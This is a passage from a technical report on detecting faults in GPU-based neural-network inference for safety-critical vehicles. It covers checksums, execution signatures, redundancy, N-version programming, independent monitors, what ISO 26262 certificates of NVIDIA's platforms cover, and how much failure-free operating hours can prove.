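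Monitoring the steps inside a kernel is harder, because thousands of threads would have to record their progress, which would slow the kernel down. Even a complete record would show only that the steps took place, and a kernel can finish every step in order and still add up the wrong cells.

### Checksums on matrix products

To check the numbers themselves, a program can calculate the row sums of a matrix product in two ways. For C = AB, it can add up each row of C. It can also add up each row of B first and multiply A by the resulting column. With e as a column of ones, the two results should be equal:

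Ce = A(Be)

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives the same totals, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a kernel returned 20 instead of 22, the first row of the product would add up to 39 instead of 41, revealing the error.

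*V-ABFT* (2026) describes an additional, weighted sum that counts the first column once, the second twice, and so on, to locate the error. In this example, the weighted sum would be off by 4 and the plain sum by 2, so the error is in column 4 / 2 = 2.

The check needs far less arithmetic than the multiplication, adding about 19 million operations for the layer with 14.5 billion multiply-and-add steps. Running time grows by a larger proportion. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) reports that a GPU kernel with built-in checksums took on average 8.89 per cent longer than cuBLAS.

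Whether the check can detect a systematic fault depends on how the program calculates the comparison values. *V-ABFT* describes a form in which the program attaches the row sums of B to the matrix as an extra column and runs everything through the same kernel. Suppose the kernel always leaves out the last product. In the example, it returns the rows (5, 6) and (15, 18), which add up to 11 and 33. The same mistake produces 11 and 33 in the extra column, so the check raises no alarm. A separate program that calculates A(Be) correctly gets 41 and 93, which don't match the row sums and so reveal the fault. Developers should therefore use separate and preferably very simple code to calculate the comparison values when checking for systematic faults.

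Some faults would still go undetected. If a kernel swaps two values in the same row, the plain sum stays the same but the weighted sum changes. If the program loads the wrong weights, both calculations use them and their results match. Developers can detect this by calculating the sums of the correct weights in advance and storing them with the program.

Rounding also makes the two totals differ slightly even when there is no fault, so the check needs a tolerance. For 16-bit formats, the standard error bounds are too loose to provide one. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, therefore measured the differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bfloat16 and used them to estimate a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. When Khosla flipped bits in finished products, the check detected 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent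 (76 per cent) and none of the 600 errors in the lowest digits.

In these tests, the check allowed a row's sum to differ by up to about 13, with inputs between −1 and 1. If a kernel leaves out one product in a single output, the sum changes by at most 1, and the check can't detect it. When every output lacks its last product, the differences add up, and a rough calculation suggests that a separately computed checksum would raise an alarm in about seven out of ten multiplications.

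At a rate of one false alarm per million matrix multiplications, a network that performs 100 of them per image and processes 30 images per second would have a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. Repeating the calculation with the same kernel may not clear a false alarm, because the kernel would usually round in the same way. Quantised networks avoid the problem where they multiply and add integers, because the two totals then have to match exactly.

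Checksums also often miss real hardware faults. Khosla cites a 2025 study in which Ma and colleagues examined 15 data-centre machines that had produced silent errors. Even with 32-bit arithmetic, checksums failed to flag the corruption on 14 of them, probably because the errors were small compared with the rest of the matrix.

The checking code can contain faults too. Khosla's analysis program originally did not count differences that were not finite numbers as errors, which lowered some measured detection rates by up to 14 percentage points. In a vehicle, the same mistake would hide some of the largest errors.

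### Execution signatures and diagnostic coverage

Checksums on the product cover only the final numbers. *On the Safe Deployment of Matrix Multiplication in Massively Parallel Safety-Related Systems* uses execution signatures, the per-thread checksums described earlier, to check the intermediate steps as well. The system compares the finished signatures with stored ones or with those of a second run. Fernández and colleagues developed the method for CPUs in 2021 and added it to CUTLASS kernels on NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier NX in 2022.

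The signatures were tested by flipping each bit of both input matrices in turn and repeating the multiplication after each flip. For two 80 × 80 matrices of 32-bit numbers, that means 409,600 runs. The diagnostic coverage was the share of flips that changed the signatures.

Detection depended on the type of checksum and on how often the threads updated it. An XOR checksum missed many flips because a thread may use the same wrong number an even number of times, and the identical changes then cancel out. A one's complement sum, which adds numbers and feeds any overflow back into the total, detected every flip when the threads updated it at every multiplication.

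IEC 61508 distinguishes low, medium and high diagnostic coverage. The table shows how long the 80 × 80 multiplication took with the fastest suitable signature, compared with the same multiplication without one.

| Diagnostic coverage | Without compiler optimisation | With full optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Low (60 to 90%) | 1.01 times | 1.44 times |
| Medium (90 to 99%) | 1.09 times | 3.33 times |
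| High (99% or more) | 1.09 times | 3.70 times |

A real perception system would need the optimised multiplication and would have to accept that the checksum makes it take 3.7 times as long. The relative slowdown is smaller without optimisation, but the unoptimised multiplication took about a thousand times as long as the optimised one even before the checksum was added. Some other checksums made the optimised multiplication up to about 100 times slower.

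A system with two channels can use a signature that takes less computation. Under IEC 61508, a SIL 3 function needs high coverage with a single channel, but medium coverage can be enough with two. Developers can also run the protected multiplication only at intervals, on known inputs. A 1-millisecond test run ten times per second uses 1 per cent of the time. It can detect permanent damage, but will miss a temporary upset between tests.

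All these figures concern random hardware faults. The researchers took their reference signatures from running the same kernel without flipped bits. If that kernel always leaves out a product, the reference contains the same omission, and the signatures match every time. Coverage of 100 per cent is therefore no evidence that the kernel is correct.

The figures are also limited as evidence about hardware because the researchers flipped the bits before the GPU started, so they didn't test faults in its arithmetic units or schedulers. According to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, single bit flips are a minority of the errors that faults in a GPU's circuits cause. The method also requires changes to the kernel's source code, so users can't add it to cuBLAS.

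### Running the same kernel twice on one GPU

Safety microcontrollers often contain two cores in lockstep, which execute the same program, usually with a short delay between them, while the hardware compares their outputs. Ordinary GPUs lack this arrangement, but they contain many identical multiprocessors. Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues proposed using these multiprocessors for redundancy in *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems* (2019). In their design, a lockstep microcontroller launches a kernel on the GPU twice and compares the results.

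Without control over the scheduling, both copies of a block may run on the same multiprocessor, where a damaged circuit could affect both. Alcaide and colleagues designed two scheduling policies to prevent this:

- **HALF** gives each copy its own half of the multiprocessors, and both copies run at the same time.
- **SRRS** runs one copy after the other on the whole GPU, but starts the second copy on a different multiprocessor, so that every block runs in a different place.

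Both policies were tested on a simulated GPU with six multiprocessors, using 11 benchmark programs. Compared with running two copies under normal scheduling, HALF increased the kernels' running time by at most 10 per cent and barely affected nine of the programs. SRRS increased it by up to 99 per cent. HALF works better for kernels that leave much of the GPU unused, and SRRS for those that need most of it or finish very quickly. The manufacturer would have to build these policies into its scheduler.

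*Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* (2019) describes the group's version for unmodified GPUs, in which the program puts the two copies of a kernel into separate streams. Launching them one after the other delays the second by at least 9 microseconds. Very short kernels would finish before their copies start, so they run on the microcontroller instead. The developer has to reorganise very large kernels so that two copies fit on the GPU together.

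Redundancy slowed many programs only slightly, but one took 32.5 times as long because of the extra data transfers and the comparison of a large output. Reorganising its kernel so that the copies could overlap made it about 2.5 times slower still.

This version relies on a multiprocessor never running threads from two streams at once. That is doubtful, since the group's own simulation study describes GPU scheduling in which blocks from two kernels share a multiprocessor. Bakita and Anderson's partitioning tool could keep the copies apart, but it depends on an undocumented function.

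Alcaide and colleagues classify software faults as systematic, expect developers to have reduced the risk by other means, and don't claim to detect them. Like comparing two GPUs, comparing two copies on one GPU can't reveal the size-dependent cuBLAS fault. It exposes a data race only by chance. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* (Andriotis, Serrano Cases and colleagues, 2023) later applied the idea to another manufacturer's chips.

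### Different programs for the same task

Developers can protect against software faults with N-version programming, which means writing several programs for the same task and using the majority output. If only one of three programs gives a wrong output, the majority is still correct. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

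Of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened only about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the 45 faults found occurred in more than one program.

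The students had misunderstood the same difficult points. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

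The experiment used one small task and mostly inexperienced programmers, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson showed that multiplying the failure rates of a voting system's programs is not a valid way to calculate the system's reliability, but they didn't conclude that such systems are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. Demonstrating less than one failure in a billion hours would take billions of hours of testing.

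In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs contained the same mistake of using the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

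Using a different programming language often did not prevent programs from failing together. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that produced 56 per cent of all failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged only 173 failures. The groups affected by the shared mistake gained little, since up to 419 failures remained after the vote.

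Neural networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found in 2020 that image classifiers with very different structures were wrong on many of the same images, far more often than would be expected by chance given their error rates. A second network trained on the same photographs is therefore weak protection when the first fails to recognise an unusual pedestrian, because it may well fail too.

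Developers can detect a fault in the inference software without a second network by running the same weights through two independent sets of software, for example NVIDIA's libraries on the GPU and separately written code on another processor. The cuBLAS fault would then affect only one channel. Using different chips would also expose a design fault that exists in only one of them. Alcaide and colleagues say that NVIDIA announced a driving platform of this kind in 2018, with different software on the CPU, the GPU and two other accelerators. They criticised the cost of developing and verifying everything more than once.

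The channels must not share too much. If both start from a model file that PyTorch exported incorrectly, they will agree on the wrong answer. The channels round differently, so the system can't compare their outputs bit by bit. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes comparing what the outputs mean instead, for example whether both channels report the same object with enough confidence. This avoids false alarms from rounding, but a fault that shifts every object slightly can go undetected unless the limits on how far the outputs may differ are tight.

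### Tests with software faults instead of bit flips

Researchers usually evaluate runtime safety measures by flipping bits, which is easy to automate and fits the standards' requirements for random hardware faults. Apparently no one has published a study that plants faults in a graph compiler and counts how many the runtime safety measures detect. The closest evidence comes from tools for developers.

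In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. One mistake in vLLM lowered a model's score on a standard test by nearly 30 per cent without producing an error message, and developers spent months looking for the cause. Among the resolved reports, 24.5 per cent of the causes were in kernels and 19.4 per cent were precision problems. The rest were in the framework or in its description of the model.

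Their tool compares the intermediate results with those of a slower program that is known to work. To separate faults from rounding, it calculates

R = ‖X_T − Y‖ / ‖X_R − Y‖

Here X_T is the result under test, X_R is the slower program's result at the same low precision, and Y is the slower program's result at full precision. The tool adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If R is close to 1, the software under test is about as accurate as rounding allows. If R rises sharply at one layer and stays high, that layer probably contains the fault. The tool identified the cause at the first attempt in 80 per cent of the benchmark cases.

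A vehicle could use the same comparison on occasional images. If a reference calculation on the CPU took three seconds and the camera delivered 30 images per second, the system could check one image in 90. It would soon detect a fault that affects every image, though developers should have found such a fault before release. It would miss most faults that affect only rare images, and each result would come too late to stop a dangerous action.

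Another tool, TrainCheck, checks a network's training as it runs against rules derived from correct training runs. According to *torchtest2* (2026), it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, many of them in compilers and frameworks. But many of the rules would not apply to a trained network in operation, because its weights no longer change.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) divides silent faults into nine categories and concludes that no universal check can reliably detect them all. A diagnostic coverage figure for software would therefore depend heavily on which faults the testers chose to plant. It would still be more relevant to systematic faults than a figure based on bit flips.

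### A simpler monitor that can stop the system

Engineers can check whether the neural network's effect is dangerous instead of checking its calculation. For example, a network may use camera images to plan a robot's fast movements around people, while a simple laser scanner stops the robot whenever anything comes too close. The scanner doesn't need to recognise people, and its short program is much easier to verify. If the stop works every time, a fault in the network causes lost production instead of an injury.

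*SafeDSE* (2026) calls this pattern "doer/checker". Its comparison of safety architectures lists no protection against hardware faults for a checker on the same processor as the doer. A checker on another processor remains available when the doer's processor fails, and a checker with a different implementation doesn't reproduce the doer's systematic faults. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) describes a suitable place for such a checker, a small group of cores beside the high-performance part of the system. At least some of these cores run in lockstep.

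This works only if the system has a safe state, a condition it can stay in without endangering anyone. Knight and Leveson mention two early examples, each of which ran two different programs and compared them. If the programs disagreed, the railway in Gothenburg switched its signals to red. The slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 disconnected, because the crew could still land safely without it.

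Alcaide and colleagues argued in 2019 that when a car has no attentive driver, a monitor can detect a GPU failure but can't guarantee safety, because the car has to keep making driving decisions. They concluded that the GPU's function must itself reach ASIL D. Their argument is convincing if nothing else can control the car. But if a separate fallback system can stop the car, engineers can make a limited safety guarantee, provided that the monitor hands over control early enough.

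Suppose the fallback detects obstacles up to 80 metres away, needs 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At speed v, the car needs this distance to stop:

d = 0.5 v + v² / (2 × 5)

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the distance is 105 metres, so the fallback may hit a stationary obstacle. The distance falls to 80 metres at about 26 metres per second (93 km/h). To keep the guarantee, the monitor must prevent the main system from driving faster than this, even when nothing has failed. The guarantee also depends on the road surface and the fallback's sensors, and it doesn't cover a car approaching from behind.

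The fallback itself becomes safety-critical, and it must not share the main system's faults. If both use the same GPU library, one fault could disable both. The fallback also needs its own power supply, and it has to be tested regularly because nobody would otherwise notice that it had failed.

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so some functions have to continue after a fault. Two channels are not enough, because if they disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is right. With three channels, two can outvote a faulty third, but only if neither has the same fault. Repeating the calculation helps after a temporary hardware upset and sometimes after a data race, but after a repeatable software fault the system has to switch to different software.

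The table shows which faults each measure can detect. A repeatable software fault is a fault in a library, compiler or kernel that always produces the same wrong result for the same input.

| Measure | Random hardware fault | Repeatable software fault | Data race | Chip design fault | Missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility limits | Large errors | Implausible results only | Implausible results only | Implausible results only | No |
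| Time-out | If the result is late | If the result is late | If the result is late | If the result is late | Yes |
| Program-flow monitoring | Missing or misplaced steps | Missing or misplaced steps | Missing or misplaced steps | Missing or misplaced steps | Only with time limits |
| Matrix checksums, calculated by separate code | Errors above the tolerance | Errors above the tolerance | Errors above the tolerance | Sometimes | No |
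| Execution signatures | Most, within the protected kernel | No | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Same kernel on different multiprocessors | Most | No | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Different software on different hardware, with comparison | Most | If the channels don't share it | Usually | If the chips don't share it | Only with a time-out |
| Independent monitor with a safe state | Dangerous effects it can measure | Dangerous effects it can measure | Dangerous effects it can measure | Dangerous effects it can measure | If it reacts in time |

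## What a safety case can claim for a GPU platform

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a car that detects pedestrians with a neural network, no single company has all the evidence. One firm designs the chip, another may write the operating system, and a third trains the network. The car maker combines their work and has to argue that the result is safe, although it can't inspect most of the parts.

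### Components developed for an assumed use

A chip maker usually doesn't know which cars will contain its chip. ISO 26262 allows it to develop the chip anyway, as a "safety element out of context". The chip maker assumes a use, such as processing camera images for automatic braking, and derives safety requirements from it, each with an ASIL. It then develops the chip to meet those requirements. It states its assumptions and what the buyer must do in a safety manual.

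The integrator, the firm that builds the chip into a system, derives its own requirements from the hazards of the actual vehicle and compares them with the supplier's assumptions. Suppose the supplier states in the manual that the chip will report an internal fault within 100 milliseconds, and requires an external timer in case the chip hangs. If the car needs the report within 80 milliseconds, the integrator has to add a faster check, redesign the system or persuade the supplier to change the chip. If the integrator leaves out the timer, the supplier's evidence does not apply to that car, even if the chip works as described.

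A mismatch between the assumed and the real use is a systematic fault, because every car of that model has it. Both firms can easily miss it, since each tests its work against its own requirements.

### What assessors confirmed for NVIDIA's platform

NVIDIA's vehicle platform combines the Orin chip, which contains a GPU and CPU cores, with the operating system DRIVE OS. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has assessed several parts of the platform. The table shows the assessments NVIDIA lists and the level that Burke's *Safe Travels* gives for an earlier version of DRIVE OS.

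| Part | What TÜV SÜD did | Level under ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Core development processes | Certified them | ASIL D |
| DRIVE OS 5.2 | Certified it | ASIL B |
| DRIVE OS 6.0 | Certified it | ASIL D |
| Orin chip | Assessed the concept and the product | ASIL D for systematic faults, ASIL B for random faults |
| Orin board | Assessed the concept | ASIL D |
| Orin chip and board together | Assessed the concept | ASIL D |

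A safety case can't simply claim that "DRIVE OS is certified", because the level depends on the version. A version's certification status can also change. NVIDIA quoted the head of TÜV SÜD's rail subsidiary as saying that version 6.0 conformed to ASIL D "pending final certification activities". By May 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed that version as certified.

The list includes an assessment of the finished product only for the chip. For the board, and for the board and chip together, it includes only a concept assessment, which examines how the designers plan to meet the requirements and gives less assurance.

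TÜV SÜD assessed the chip as a safety element out of context, according to *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*, an announcement on a robotics forum. The chip is rated ASIL D for systematic faults but ASIL B for random hardware failures. Under ISO 26262, an ASIL D design should control at least 99 per cent of the random hardware failures that could directly cause a dangerous event, compared with 90 per cent at ASIL B. A function that needs ASIL D therefore requires further hardware outside the chip, such as a second Orin. An identical chip gives almost no protection against systematic faults, so for those the integrator would have to rely on the ASIL D assessment, which mainly concerns how NVIDIA developed the chip.

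Thor, the newer chip, is not on NVIDIA's list of assessments. NVIDIA describes it as "developed for" ISO 26262, which is a statement of intent. Trade reports can make it unclear whether a product has been certified or only designed to meet a standard. AEE Mobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* calls NVIDIA's newer Halos OS "safety-certified", but describes the operating system inside it as "designed to meet" ASIL D requirements.

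Other suppliers offer similar combinations. The Texas Instruments TDA4VM is a driver-assistance chip with its own neural-network accelerator. Its data sheet also lists the main part of the chip as ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random faults. A separate group of microcontroller cores is meant to reach ASIL D for both. An integrator could run a simple monitor on those cores, although a fault in a shared power supply could still affect both parts of the chip.

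On a third platform, more firms share the work. *Momenta, XHeart pick QNX OS for autonomous driving platform* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the chip maker XHeart and the driving-software company Momenta chose BlackBerry's QNX operating system. TÜV Rheinland has certified a safety version of QNX to ASIL D, but that certificate doesn't cover the software that runs neural networks on XHeart's chip. An integrator also can't assume that this platform and NVIDIA's would fail independently, because a version of NVIDIA's DRIVE OS uses QNX.

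### What the certificates leave open

The integrator has to find the conditions of use in the safety manuals, because NVIDIA's announcements don't list them. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) names separate manuals for the chip, DRIVE OS and its CUDA mathematics library, as well as a document with requirements for system integrators.

ANAB, a US accreditation body, issued this certificate to NVIDIA's own inspection laboratory, which checks whether other firms' products meet the conditions in the manuals. The laboratory reviews documents for these inspections, and ANAB classifies it as a "second party" body. A favourable report can help an integrator show that it followed the manuals, but the report isn't independent evidence about NVIDIA's chip.

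The certified version of DRIVE OS 5.2 included CUDA libraries and TensorRT, according to NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future*. This certification is valuable because few suppliers have had such libraries assessed. But it applies only to the libraries in that release, used as the manual prescribes, and doesn't cover the general CUDA release on a developer's desktop. It is unclear whether the cuBLAS faults described earlier ever affected DRIVE OS.

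A platform certificate also can't cover what the integrator adds later, including the trained network, the program that the graph compiler produces from it, and the delays that arise when the car's other programs run at the same time. Certified software can also still contain faults. NVIDIA (2025) reports 7 million lines of safety-assessed code. At an illustrative rate of one remaining fault per 10,000 lines, that code would contain 700 faults.

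Security certificates support different claims. sec-certs, a collection of such certificates, includes NVIDIA's hypervisor for Orin, the program that keeps several operating systems apart on one chip. A Dutch laboratory finished evaluating the hypervisor in February 2026. The evaluation supports the claim that one system can't access another's data without permission, but it doesn't show how much the systems slow each other down through memory traffic.

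### Evidence for a chip that its user can't inspect

Integrators can gather much of the missing evidence themselves. *Assurance Argument Elements for Off-the-Shelf, Complex Computational Hardware* (Ashmore and Sharp, 2020), from the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, lists 28 activities for this purpose. Ashmore and Sharp deliberately leave out how the manufacturer designed and made the chip. They consider it practically impossible to show that such a chip is suitable for all possible software, so the evidence has to concern the software that will actually run on it.

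The activities support four assertions: the hardware works in general, it works in unlikely situations, the system detects errors, and information stays protected. Documenting and justifying the chip's configuration is the only activity that supports all four. Cache settings, power-management settings and updates to the microcode (the built-in low-level code that controls how the chip executes instructions) can change the chip's behaviour considerably. The integrator therefore has to control these settings and check them during operation. Debugging features need particular attention because manufacturers may develop them less rigorously than functions meant for normal use.

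Ashmore and Sharp also want developers to run every training, test and verification sample on the final hardware, or a carefully chosen selection if there are too many. To avoid finding differences late in a project, developers can first compare the training computer and the final chip using simple models. Since manufacturing variations can affect timing, developers should run some tests on every individual chip.

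Test inputs should come from four sets:

- everything the network can accept
- what it should expect in normal use
- what it could receive after a failure elsewhere, such as a damaged camera
- what an attacker might send

Some inputs take longer to process than others. Certain networks skip their last layers when an image is easy, so a test with only easy images would underestimate the longest running time. On some processors, arithmetic is slower with numbers extremely close to zero. Recording data for accident investigators can also delay the network if the recorder uses the same chip.

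Most of this work doesn't require source code, so the list is useful for GPUs. But the integrator still needs the manufacturer to disclose errata, and tests can't rule out faults in untested conditions. Ashmore and Sharp write that much work remains before all the activities become normal engineering practice.

*Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content* (Ashmore and Sharp, 2022) separates a program from the "substrate" on which it runs, and explains why ordinary requirements aren't enough for a substrate such as a chip. A program has a limited purpose that its developers can describe in requirements, but a chip supports countless programs, and its behaviour ranges from its instructions down to the physics of its transistors, so any list of requirements for it will be incomplete. The paper proposes eight topics for the developer and the regulator to discuss, and applies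 them to an object detector on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier.

| Topic | Example for the object detector |
|---|---|
| Initialisation | Someone leaves a debugging feature switched on |
| Interference | Other programs disturb the detector |
| Environment | Active sensors on several nearby vehicles affect the chip |
| Integration | The system lacks a second, simpler detector on separate hardware |
| Malicious activity | The chip contains a hidden circuit that an attacker can use |
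| Experience | The developer expects the program to run on the GPU, but part of it runs on another accelerator |
| Documentation | The manual contains errors or leaves out a feature |
| Development | The developer tests on a GPU, but the car uses a different accelerator |

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network that published this paper, lists its own objectives for autonomous systems in SCSC (2022). Under these objectives, developers should use appropriate standards for the software and hardware, and faults in either must not lead to incorrect outputs. The rest of the system must tolerate any incorrect outputs that still occur.

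Engineers often run ordinary software of unknown quality in a closed environment and check all its inputs and outputs. The club considers this unsuitable for machine-learning libraries because they are involved in too much of the system. Its alternatives are to gather extra evidence for the functions the network uses, compare independently developed libraries, or rewrite the chosen algorithm from scratch. All three are possible for a small network, but rewriting fast kernels for a large one would be very expensive.

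The club says that the objectives are still better justified in theory than in practice, and it does not yet consider them "proven through use".

### A short argument for one function

Consider a car that uses Orin and DRIVE OS 6.0 to detect pedestrians. Assume that other evidence has shown the trained network to be good enough. The main claim is that the car delivers the trained network's result within 30 milliseconds of each image, or else a separate monitor slows or stops the car safely. The table breaks this claim into smaller ones.

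| Claim | Main evidence | Does it rest on the supplier's word? |
|---|---|---|
| The installed program matches the trained network within a justified tolerance | Tests of each layer and of the whole network on Orin | No, for the tested inputs |
| The libraries contain no dangerous fault that these tests miss | Certificate for DRIVE OS and NVIDIA's list of known faults | Yes |
| Results arrive within 30 milliseconds | Timing tests with every other program running | Partly, because NVIDIA hasn't published all its scheduling rules |
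| No design mistake in the chip affects the network | Assessment of Orin and its errata | Yes |
| The chip detects enough random hardware failures | NVIDIA's failure analysis and TÜV SÜD's assessment | Mostly, because the integrator can provoke only some failures |
| The car meets the conditions in the safety manuals | The integrator's review and tests | No, but the supplier decides what the conditions are |
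| The car runs the tested configuration | Checksums of the installed files and checks of the chip's settings | Partly, because NVIDIA's software reports some settings |
| The monitor acts in time if the detector fails | Verification of the monitor and braking tests | No, if the monitor uses none of NVIDIA's parts |

An independent assessor makes the supplier's claims more credible, but the integrator still has to take them on trust because the full evidence stays with NVIDIA and TÜV SÜD.

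More testing by the integrator can strengthen the claims about hidden library faults and chip design mistakes, but it can't replace the supplier's evidence. The monitor reduces how much safety depends on those claims. However, an unnecessary stop triggered by the monitor can be dangerous on a motorway, so the safety case has to address that risk.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes monitoring its AI driving model with independent safety checks. These checks can catch a bad decision by the model even if they run on the same chip. To support the last claim in the table, however, they would have to work when the chip or its libraries fail, so at least the final check should run elsewhere.

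### What failure-free hours can prove

Suppliers often point out that many customers have used a product for years without a problem. Statistics can show how much such experience is worth. If a system fails at a constant rate r per hour, the probability of seeing no failure in T hours is

P = e^(−rT)

To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below r, engineers need this probability to be at most 5 per cent. This is the case when rT is about 3, so

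T ≈ 3 / r

ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one failure in 100 million hours for random hardware failures at ASIL D. To show the same rate for all failures, engineers would need 300 million hours without a failure. A single car would take about 34,000 years, but 100,000 cars could accumulate those hours in 3,000 hours each. If one failure occurs during the trial, the required total rises to about 470 million hours.

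ISO 26262 allows such arguments under the name "proven in use", with stricter targets but less statistical confidence. For ASIL D, it requires fewer than one potentially dangerous incident in a billion hours, at 70 per cent confidence. Demonstrating this takes about 1.2 billion hours of use without any such incident.

NVIDIA is far from such totals in self-driving cars, even if its chips have many more hours in other uses. In *Driving Toward a Safer Future*, it counted more than 800 autonomous test vehicles. At 2,000 hours a year each, 800 vehicles would need almost 190 years to reach 300 million hours. According to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, none of the European projects that use NVIDIA's Hyperion vehicle platform was running as a full commercial service on public roads in October 2026.

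Demonstrating a less demanding target would be feasible. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026), a Chinese-led project for an international standard on AI safety in cars treats one incident per 10,000 operating hours as the maximum. Showing that a system stays within this limit would take 30,000 failure-free hours, or less than 40 hours from each of 800 vehicles. But the limit is 10,000 times the rate of one failure in 100 million hours.

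The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure. If engineers notice only one in ten, they need ten times as many hours to support the same claim. The cuBLAS fault shows that a library can return wrong numbers without an error message, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that such a library works correctly.

For systematic faults, operating hours also count as evidence only if they include the conditions that trigger the fault. If a fault depends only on matrix size, a second million hours with the same network adds no evidence. Hours in data centres count for less because conditions there differ from those in a car. Large fleets are most useful for finding faults that depend on unusual images or rare timing. Ashmore and Sharp treat a chip's previous use as only indirect evidence, and for only one of their four assertions.

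### Why an update can reset the count

An over-the-air update can replace the driver or the compiled network. The new version may launch kernels in a different order, choose other kernels or use memory differently. Hours driven with the old version are then evidence about a program the car no longer runs. For example, experience with cuBLAS before CUDA 12.6 Update 2 could not have revealed the size-dependent fault, because the fault did not exist yet.

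A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for one hour a day, needs 3,000 days, or more than eight years, to collect 300 million hours. With an update every three months, it collects only about 9 million hours per version. If no failure occurs in that time, this shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 3 million hours, a limit roughly 33 times the ASIL D figure. NVIDIA advertises its approach to safety as "easily updatable over the air", but frequent updates make this kind of evidence almost impossible to collect.

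The count doesn't always have to restart at zero. If developers can show that a kernel's machine code is identical in both versions and that the new version calls it in the same way, the kernel's record of correct arithmetic still applies. Its timing record doesn't, because a new driver can change when the kernel runs. Experience with the physical chip also remains valid to the extent that the new software uses the chip in the same way.

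Never updating is also unsafe, because known faults and security gaps would stay in the car. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends that a system keep its last working configuration in case an update fails. It also warns that reverting may be undesirable if the update was meant to fix a serious flaw, so the system needs a safe state it can stay in for a long time. The club expects normal engineering processes to cope with changes to supporting software and hardware. This seems optimistic for GPU software, because small changes have often activated dormant faults. A sensible policy is to update safety-related software only for a stated reason, compare the old and new kernels, and repeat the layer, network and timing tests each time.

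### Whether a good process is enough for the highest levels

Tests and field experience cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates for new software, so the standards rely on strict development methods. Safety engineers disagree about whether these methods can justify a claim at ASIL D or SIL 4.

Supporters point out that aviation authorities have long approved airliner software largely on the basis of how its developers specified, reviewed and tested it, and that investigators have rarely traced a fatal crash to a coding mistake. They also argue that there is no practical alternative, since Butler and Finelli showed that demonstrating the reliability of life-critical software by statistics alone would take too long.

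Critics reply that nobody has measured how much each method reduces the failure rate. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that following a process is not sufficient, and that developers should provide direct evidence for explicit claims about the system. Developers who follow a strict process can also faithfully implement a wrong specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, much as its designers had specified.

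GPU platforms strengthen the critics' case. Airliner software usually changes slowly, whereas GPU libraries and compilers get new versions often. Checking every requirement also can't find behaviour that nobody wrote a requirement for, and Ashmore and Sharp consider it impossible to write a complete set of requirements for a complex chip.

Littlewood and Rushby proposed a more limited role for process evidence in 2012. They considered a system with a complex main channel and a second channel simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Let p be the probability that the main channel fails on a demand, and q the probability that the simple channel contains any fault. The probability that both fail on the same demand is then at most

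p × q

If the main channel fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 per cent chance that the simple channel has a fault, multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a million. This multiplication is valid even though multiplying the failure rates of two faulty programs is not, because a channel without faults never fails. However, engineers don't know either probability exactly, and the same misunderstanding could make both estimates too low.

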